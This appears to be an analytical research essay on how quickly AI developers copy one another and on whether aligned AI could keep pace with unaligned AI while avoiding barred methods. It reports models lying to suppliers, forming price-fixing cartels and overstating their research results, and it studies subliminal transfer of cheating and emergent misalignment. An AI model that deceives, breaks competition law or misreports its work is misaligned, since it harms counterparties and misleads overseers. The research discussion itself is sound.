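Other estimates cover a single skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found a shorter lag of 3.4 months between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and a closed model with the same score.

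| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the first closed model with an equal score | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model and best model overall, lenient rule | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | The same, strict rule | 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
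| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |

### Whether followers are catching up

Epoch's earlier study found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the four-month lag in early 2026 is slightly longer. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

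In the summer of 2026 the gap between Chinese and US models seemed to be closing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in performance at 6% in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Moonshot then released Kimi K3 on 16 July, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of website design and coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The lowest estimate, a gap of a couple of weeks, appears in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute.

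Broader assessments were less favourable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought it did better on tests than in practical use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the British and American institutes, found it well below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity. By late November the worry had reversed, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened controls on chips and on copying.

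The lag therefore seems somewhat longer than in early 2025, but it rises and falls with each big release and has no clear trend. Over the same years the frontier moved a long way, with Epoch's score for the best model rising from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. A lag with no clear trend behind an advancing frontier is close to the constant-lag model.

These studies pick the best follower on each day, much as Baumol picked countries that had already become rich, so they can show followers keeping pace even when individual developers lose ground. Meta's Llama models were among the strongest open-weight models in 2023, but Meta sells access to the model it released in April 2026 instead of releasing its weights. Other developers from 2023 have fallen far behind.

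The lag also gives a rough upper limit for the copying rate. A developer that did no research of its own and stayed six months behind would have to make up about 17% of its distance from the leader each month, 40 times the rate of 5% a year in the earlier country examples. Followers do a good deal of their own research, so their true copying rate must be lower. In Gan's model, which allows for this, the rate is 10.6% a month.

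The gaps are even smaller among the leading American companies. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's best model was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place. This is closer to Davidson's scenario of several competing sellers than to Kokotajlo's scenario of a monopoly.

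### The routes

For many years, methods spread between AI developers mainly through publication. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. Methods also spread when staff leave for other developers or start their own, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

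A company that sells access to a model lets its rivals study what the model can do. Releasing the weights also lets them examine its internals or train it further. Open weights let leaders learn methods from followers too, since American developers can download Chinese models as easily as anyone else.

Theft is harder to assess because successful thieves rarely disclose it. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

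### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that scores improved with both more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm or the training data. It also showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

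DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, four months later. DeepSeek says it trained an existing model on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct ones. In an experimental version trained without worked examples of reasoning, the score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. DeepSeek roughly matched o1 within six months of o1's full release, as the May 2025 update of R1 scores 142.2 on Epoch's index and o1 scores 142.8.

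OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed competitors that this line of research worked and was worth a large investment. But DeepSeek was unusually well placed to use this information. In February 2024, seven months before the announcement, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. Its own research had prepared it to use someone else's result, which Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

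DeepSeek then published R1's weights and described its method, and the next round of copying was much faster. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle, using about $30 of computing.

However, DeepSeek may not have relied on OpenAI's announcement alone to develop R1. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. US agencies now allege that DeepSeek used data from American models to train R1.

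### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model thousands or millions of questions, discards the poor answers, and trains its own model to produce answers like the remaining ones. The developer doesn't need to see the stronger model's parameters or know how it was trained.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one case at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers because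 they can pay for an expensive answer once and use it repeatedly.

According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the developer still needs a great deal of computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A distilled model can also pick up unwanted traits from its teacher model.

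On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies allege that the companies spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. China rejected the claims the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce had denied that Chinese companies distil American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

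A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing of Kimi K3 gives some support to the second view. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). But scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Fable 5 had come out only 37 days earlier. Developers usually spend months training a large model on an enormous body of text, then refine it in a shorter stage called post-training. Fable 5's answers are therefore unlikely to have shaped more than the last part of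 this process. Thezvi likewise judges Kimi K3 closer to the frontier in post-training than in the earlier stage. Moonshot could have used data from older American models sooner, so the dates do not show how much Kimi K3 owes to distillation overall.

A better test would be how much the lag grows if American companies manage to block distillation. But the United States is also restricting chip sales, so it would be hard to tell which of the two caused a longer lag.

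### How developers try to slow copying

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems. These restrictions are hard to enforce against a foreign company that hides its identity by using other people's accounts. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies have lobbied their government instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

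Developers can also look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts involved. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, expects better detection to weaken companies that depend on distillation. He calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objects only to large, covert campaigns against proprietary models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

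Hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, gives rivals less to copy. But if a developer sells its best model to the public, some of its customers may still be working for a rival. The most effective defence is not to sell access, but then the developer loses the revenue that pays for its research.

### Rediscovering a method without the paper

Copying should be easier than inventing, and an experiment that used AI models as researchers gives a rough idea of the difference. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

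Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until a run scored better by chance, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups.

The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data. One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the published result even when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

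Astra's result suggests that knowing a method can help more than spending thousands of dollars on experiments. But Astra is also a newer and stronger model than Sol, so some of its advantage may not come from the paper. Sol's 15% seems to have come from older methods it had already learned rather than from new ones. In a similar experiment, the AI company Prime Intellect also found that the winning techniques resembled published ones.

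The failures with the paper in hand are perhaps more informative, since the models had immediate access to the method but could not get its full benefit. This matches the earlier distinction between getting access to a method and learning to use it. If AI agents are better at reusing methods than at finding new ones, they should help followers more than leaders, as long as followers have agents of similar quality.

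The experiment covers one invention and a few models working without human help, so it cannot show how quickly a company with many engineers would copy SDPO. Its results may also soon be out of date, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress in the skills that AI research requires in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### How much six months is worth

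A six-month lag matters more in AI than in most industries because AI models improve much faster. If the leading economy grew 18% a year, it would be only 9% ahead of one six months behind it. By contrast, according to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. The next table shows the leader's advantage in task length at this pace and at two others.

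| Lag | Length doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 2.2 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

If progress speeds up enough, a leader's advantage can grow even as a follower shortens its lag from nine months to six. This is what thezvi means in saying that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier models were, but "the months are denser now".

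A model's value to its users doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can finish. A model that can finish tasks 2.8 times as long might be worth slightly more to users with mostly short tasks, or far more if it can now do a whole job without supervision.

The gap in Epoch's data also looks larger when measured in scores instead of time. The best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month lag comes from the same data and is shorter partly because the rule for deciding when a model has caught up is lenient.

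Differences in computing power are hard to see in test scores. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI had used for GPT-5, and the model came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but a saving of this kind would be expected if followers can skip the leader's failed experiments. However, a test score measures how well a single copy of a model performs. If two developers have equally good models, the measured lag between them is zero, but one with five times as many chips can run about five times as many copies and so get much more work and research done.

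Unreleased models could hide a further gap. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public test results, and leading companies do not always release their most capable ones. If the leader uses each new model internally for three months before selling it, and followers release theirs at once, a measured lag of six months means a true lag of nine. A leader that kept its best models for its own use would also slow copying, because rivals cannot distil a model they have no access to. Followers would have to rely on publications, departing staff, leaks and theft.

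## Copying an unaligned AI's methods while keeping constraints

An AI that works for people and within their rules could copy an unaligned AI's chip designs, but not methods that break those rules, such as fraud. How far it falls behind depends on how much of the unaligned AI's progress comes from such methods, and on whether people can find acceptable replacements for them.

### An equally good plan, not the same plan

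The optimistic position is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use, people have one about as good. Christiano reasons that most long-run plans start the same way. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, a standard example of a pointless goal, first needs money, computers, energy and security. An AI that works for people can gather the same things and decide later how to use them. Christiano calls this flexible influence, and it suits people because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

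Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, gave the argument for why shares should hold steady. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry people end up with 99% of the influence.

Strategy-stealing does not require anyone to watch the unaligned AI and imitate it. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain games cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could have used the same strategy. Wei Dai worried that an unaligned AI's plan might be too subtle for others to observe. Christiano replied that an aligned AI would not need to see the plan, because it could find the plan by the same procedure the unaligned AI had used.

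The assumption and technology diffusion are separate reasons for hope. If aligned AI can find equally good plans by itself, its own growth rate γ is close to the frontier's, so it has little need to copy. Copying matters if aligned AI finds such plans more slowly.

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to act on, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not learn to build aligned AI. Another is that people want things besides influence. If they devote only a tenth of their resources to the long run and the AI devotes all of its resources, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss. That seems too optimistic if machines replace workers, because a lasting difference in saving rates would then compound.

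### Plans that people cannot follow

Wei Dai's main objection is that a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down, would also have to respect its users' mistakes. It would therefore lose to an AI that planned far better than any person could.

Wei Dai gives the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know that the AI is getting better positions but have no idea what to do about it. The only remedy is to stop making decisions and let another AI choose every move.

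Christiano answered that people need not work out for themselves which resources are valuable. If a user expects a rival's resources to prove more useful than their own, their AI should gather those instead, by the user's own standards. In an earlier essay, which Wei Dai quotes, Christiano had proposed that people evaluate plans with help from other AI systems, so that they could judge whether a plan would work even if they could never have thought of it. Wei Dai objected that knowing in general that the opponent has better resources does not tell a chess player which move to make. Christiano ran out of time to continue, and they left the question open.

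The disagreement is partly about what people have to approve. Christiano gives the example of telling an AI to make money and then make sure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. A chess player who gives an engine a similar instruction, to win but stop when told, gives up almost no playing strength, but would lose the game by insisting on understanding each move. Deferring to people therefore reduces an AI's performance much less if they can safely approve goals and limits instead of individual actions, but this requires an AI they can trust to interpret the goals correctly.

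### Values that are a handicap in themselves

In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that good values might lose even if researchers solve these problems and AI can pursue people's values as skilfully as any other AI pursues its own. The usual alignment tax comes from the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal, and Carlsmith adds a second tax that comes from the content of the goal.

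Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that values only growth and the consumption of resources. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An AI that wanted paperclips would not do this, because it would want to turn the galaxy into paperclips. It could also agree with its rivals to slow down, which a locust has no reason to do.

How much this matters depends on the physics of expansion and war in space, which nobody knows. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence is easier than attack at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

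In Carlsmith's other examples, which are closer to ordinary life, a good agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. It has to protect fragile human bodies, and it may stop to consider whether its plan is right while a less reflective rival goes ahead. The obvious remedy is to prevent agents with more competitive but worse values from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some of this, but finds it frightening because any authority strong enough to do it could also become tyrannical or halt progress.

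### Which methods an aligned follower could use

The cost of constraints depends on which methods put the unaligned AI ahead.

| Method | Example | What an aligned follower has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-neutral | A chip that does more calculations per watt | Get the design and learn to build it |
| Usable after checking | Control software for a power grid | Verify that it is safe, then install it |
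| Barred | A false quote in a price negotiation | Do without, or find an honest substitute |

Goal-neutral methods, such as algorithms, factory layouts and chips, work equally well whatever their user wants. Nearly everything that countries have copied from one another is goal-neutral, and an aligned follower would face only the usual obstacles of access, skill and money in copying such methods.

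Checking an unaligned AI's methods before copying them adds a delay. Suppose the AI writes a million-line program that runs a power grid with less waste. An aligned operator would want to rule out hidden commands before installing it. If such checks always take a year and the frontier grows 5% a year, the delay keeps the follower about 5% behind without widening the gap.

Barred methods, such as deceit, lawbreaking and acting without a required approval, work only because their user has dropped a constraint. According to Epoch AI, AI models already use some of these methods in *Vending-Bench 2*, an Andon Labs test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier by claiming that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In Andon Labs' other business simulations,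 the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, recognised that price-fixing might break American competition law but went on to propose similar arrangements anyway. An honest competitor could copy these businesses' stock control and sales forecasts but not the false quote, though it could look for a distributor that really did charge less.

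Whether a method is checkable or barred depends on the tools people have for checking it. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof whoever found it, so people can safely use a proof from an AI they do not trust. There is no comparable test for a plan to influence an election. People have to bar any method they cannot check, and Wei Dai's objection is, in effect, that this would bar too many of the best methods.

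### One-off losses and growing losses

Let *U* be the productivity the follower would reach if it instantly copied every method its constraints allow. The frontier's productivity, *T*, grows at rate *g*.

As with technology that fits a country's conditions poorly, the effect on the gap depends on whether the loss is a fixed share of productivity or grows with every advance. If the barred methods account for a fixed 10% of the frontier's productivity, *U* is always 0.9*T*. If ordinary copying would leave the frontier 1.2 times as productive as the follower, losing the barred methods raises that ratio to 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. The ratio then stays there, at least while returns to capital diminish.

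Now suppose that a fraction *b* of every new advance is barred. The usable methods then improve at only (1 − *b*)*g*, so

$$\frac{T}{U} = e^{bgt}.$$

If *b* is a tenth and the frontier grows 5% a year, *U* grows 4.5% a year and the gap widens by half a percentage point a year. The follower's relative productivity then halves about every 139 years. Copying the usable methods faster cannot prevent this. At the 18% growth of Korinek and Suh's automated economy, the same barred fraction widens the gap by 1.8 points a year, and the follower's relative productivity halves every 39 years.

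Checking can produce the same result. A check that always takes a year adds a fixed delay, but new methods might get harder to check as they get more complex. If the delay lengthens by a tenth of a year every year, the methods the follower uses improve at only nine tenths of the frontier's rate, as if a tenth of every advance were barred.

Constraints on how a developer does research are less harmful than constraints on which results it can use, because a developer barred from a research method may still be able to use what others discover with it. Suppose each round of experiments takes 30 days, and an aligned developer needs three more days for human approval. Its own research then improves its methods by about 4.5% a year, while the frontier's improve by 5%. If the frontier's results are goal-neutral, the developer can copy them. With a copying rate of 5% a year, the Nelson–Phelps gap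 settles at about 1.09.

The approval delay matters much more if research speeds up and approval does not. If experiments take three days instead of 30, the frontier's methods improve by 50% a year, and three days of approval halve the aligned developer's pace to 25%. The gap then settles at 6 if the copying rate is still 5%, and at 1.5 if copying also becomes ten times faster. Under the logistic equation, a copying rate of 5% would not stop the gap from growing.

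### Finding substitutes

An aligned follower can also look for permitted ways to get the same result as a barred method. If it immediately replaces four fifths of the barred advances, the gap in the 5% example still compounds, but it widens by 0.1 points a year instead of 0.5.

Finding the substitutes late may be enough, as long as the follower eventually finds all of them. Suppose the follower finds an equally good substitute for each barred advance after 20 years. It then always lacks only the last 20 years of barred advances, so the gap settles at $e^{0.1 \times 0.05 \times 20}$, or about 1.11.

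| What the constraints rule out | Usable methods' productivity relative to the frontier after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A tenth of every advance, no substitutes | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| The same, four fifths replaced at once | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| The same, all replaced after 20 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Some barred methods have obvious substitutes. Warranties and outside audits can win customers whom a rival wins by lying, and AI reviewers can shorten the wait for human approval. Threats are harder to replace. An AI that does not need to breathe could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people could not make the same threat in return. Christiano also describes a group with 1% of the world's resources that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority cares too much about the world to copy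 this, so it would need defences instead.

A majority can also make barred methods less profitable. Competition authorities fine cartels, so a company that fixes prices may lose more than it gains. This narrows the gap by setting the leader back instead of helping the follower catch up. Christiano argues more generally that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad without having to do the same. But enforcement depends on power, and people who waited until their share of resources had shrunk might no longer have enough.

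The gain from deceit itself may be fairly small. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models became more deceptive even when instructed to be truthful.

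If deceit caused the whole rise in sales, an honest seller would sell about 6% less than a dishonest one. That is probably an upper limit, because the models may also have learned better honest arguments. The loss also seems more likely to be one-off than to grow, since deceived customers tend to become more careful. In elections, though, a small gain in votes can decide who makes the rules.

### What safety training costs so far

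Most measurements of the alignment tax compare a model's test scores before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in the model's reasoning performance, or zero if there is no drop.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the training data. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested two kinds of safety training on a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Training on examples that include reasoning about a request before the answer lowered average reasoning accuracy by 7.09%. Training the model to refuse harmful requests outright made it safer but lowered accuracy by 30.91%.

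Later work suggests that developers can avoid much of this loss of capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, including safety training that leaves unchanged the parameters most important for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the first stage of training to encourage good behaviour, and finds only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

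Each of these figures measures the loss for one model at one time, so it corresponds to the one-off 10% in the table. To find out whether the loss grows, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on successive generations of models. A loss that stayed at 7% would leave a fixed gap, but one that rose from 7% to 8% to 9% would be a warning, even though each figure looks modest.

Test questions also have correct answers that a model can reach without lying, so they cannot show how much money honesty costs in business. Vending-Bench comes closer to measuring this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse on the test. It still joined price cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the earlier models' deception. Fable 5, released less than two weeks later, went back to deceptive negotiation.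 This pattern is consistent with honesty costing money, but the models differ in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would run the same model with and without the honesty constraint.

### When copied answers carry values

Distillation may be an exception to the assumption so far that a follower who copies a method gets only the method. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

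Researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything else, and trained a second copy, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that earlier training had made misaligned. Its student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, although they had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

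The effect largely depended on the teacher and student having been developed from the same base model. For example, numbers from a version of GPT-4.1 did not pass the owl preference to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If two models start with the same parameters, a small step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also tends to move its parameters in the direction the teacher's had moved, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examines models' internal activity and similarly finds that much of the signal is specific to each model.

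Later experiments have tested more serious traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of a Qwen model so that it cheated in a chess test, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They then trained students from the same base model on 100,000 number sequences generated by the altered model. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not learned to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

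These students learned from both the numbers and the probabilities that the teacher gave to alternative numbers, which carry more information than the text. The researchers present the result as proof that such transfer is possible, but they do not estimate how often it happens in commercial training.

| Teacher and student | Trait | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same Qwen base model | Cheating at chess | 58.3% of games, against 10.9% before training |
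| Qwen teacher, Nemotron student | Counting letters | 9.5% correct, against 9.3% for a control student |
| Same Qwen base model | Preference for cats | Names cats in 57–80% of answers |
| Qwen teacher, Llama student | Preference for cats | Names cats in a few percent of answers, against none before |

The first two rows are from Dubiński and colleagues. The last two are from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), in which both students learned from the same million number sequences. Using a different base model clearly weakens the effect, but the Llama result shows that it does not fully prevent it.

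Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined the condition more closely with small models whose history they knew. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students trained on the teacher's numbers preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any control student did. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did. Among the students that beat every control, preference typically rose by 35 percentage points when the models were the same and by less than one point when they differed.

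When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, preferences also passed between different models, and Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical ones. A company that buys a closed model's answers usually sees the text but not the full probabilities, though it can see both if the weights are open. Ordinary prose may also carry traits between more kinds of models than numbers do, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a study in which traits passed between model families through natural language.

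Distilling an unaligned model therefore seems riskiest for an aligned developer when the developer's own model comes from the same open-weight base. This could easily happen, because many developers start from the same few Qwen or Llama models. Removing every answer that mentions a harmful subject would not eliminate the risk.

### Learning from bad examples

A developer might also train a model on examples of barred conduct to teach it the skill involved. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that such training can change a model's behavior far beyond that skill. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and was not told about. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent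 misalignment.

The deceit seems to have mattered more than the flawed code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned.

Subjects other than programming also have this effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations had similar effects on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

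But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of task performance. The Llama model with the 40.7% rate has 70 billion parameters, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement, since the measured rate changes substantially with the judge that scores the answers and the threshold it uses (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

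These results are evidence against copying all of an unaligned AI's conduct and trying to remove the bad parts afterwards. They also suggest that the damage is often avoidable, and that avoiding it reduces what the model learns about the task by less than a tenth.

### Rebuilding from the idea

A developer can instead learn how a method works and build its own version, as the Berkeley group did after DeepSeek described how it had trained R1. The new model learns from the developer's own data and rewards, not from the original model's answers. People can read and test a description of an algorithm because it is short, but nobody can tell what values a million lists of numbers carry.

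Rebuilding a method from its description is slower, because the developer has to rediscover what the description leaves out. In Epoch AI's experiment, Claude Fable 5 could not match a published training method even with the paper. But if growth rates differ by 1 percentage point, cutting the copying rate from 20% to 10% a year only raises the steady-state gap from 1.05 to 1.1. An aligned developer could reasonably accept that larger gap to avoid importing another model's goals, provided it still copied fast enough to keep the gap from growing.

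Rebuilding is also a limited safeguard, because an unaligned AI could publish a design with a deliberate flaw, such as a chip with a backdoor. People would still have to check what they built, which would take longer for more complicated designs.

### When aligned AI is ahead

Copying also helps unaligned followers. If aligned AI had an early lead, copying would keep that lead from growing ever larger, so the lead alone would not ensure safety.

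The unaligned follower also has an advantage, because it can use everything the aligned leader invents. Skills may spread more easily than constraints. In tests of 32 models, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that distillation and later training may systematically weaken a model's safeguards, so a copy of an aligned model could be nearly as capable but less safe.

This asymmetry gives people a reason to do as much research as they can. Aligned developers can use all of their own inventions, so they lose only part of what unaligned AI invents. If the frontier grows 5% a year and constraints bar a tenth of unaligned AI's advances, the gap widens by 0.5 percentage points a year when unaligned AI makes every advance. When aligned developers make nine tenths of the advances, only a hundredth of the total is barred, and the gap widens by 0.05 points a year. At that rate, the follower's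 relative productivity takes almost 1,400 years to halve.

Aligned developers could try to protect their lead by keeping their methods secret, but secrecy would also slow other aligned developers, who would then contribute fewer of the advances that everyone can use.
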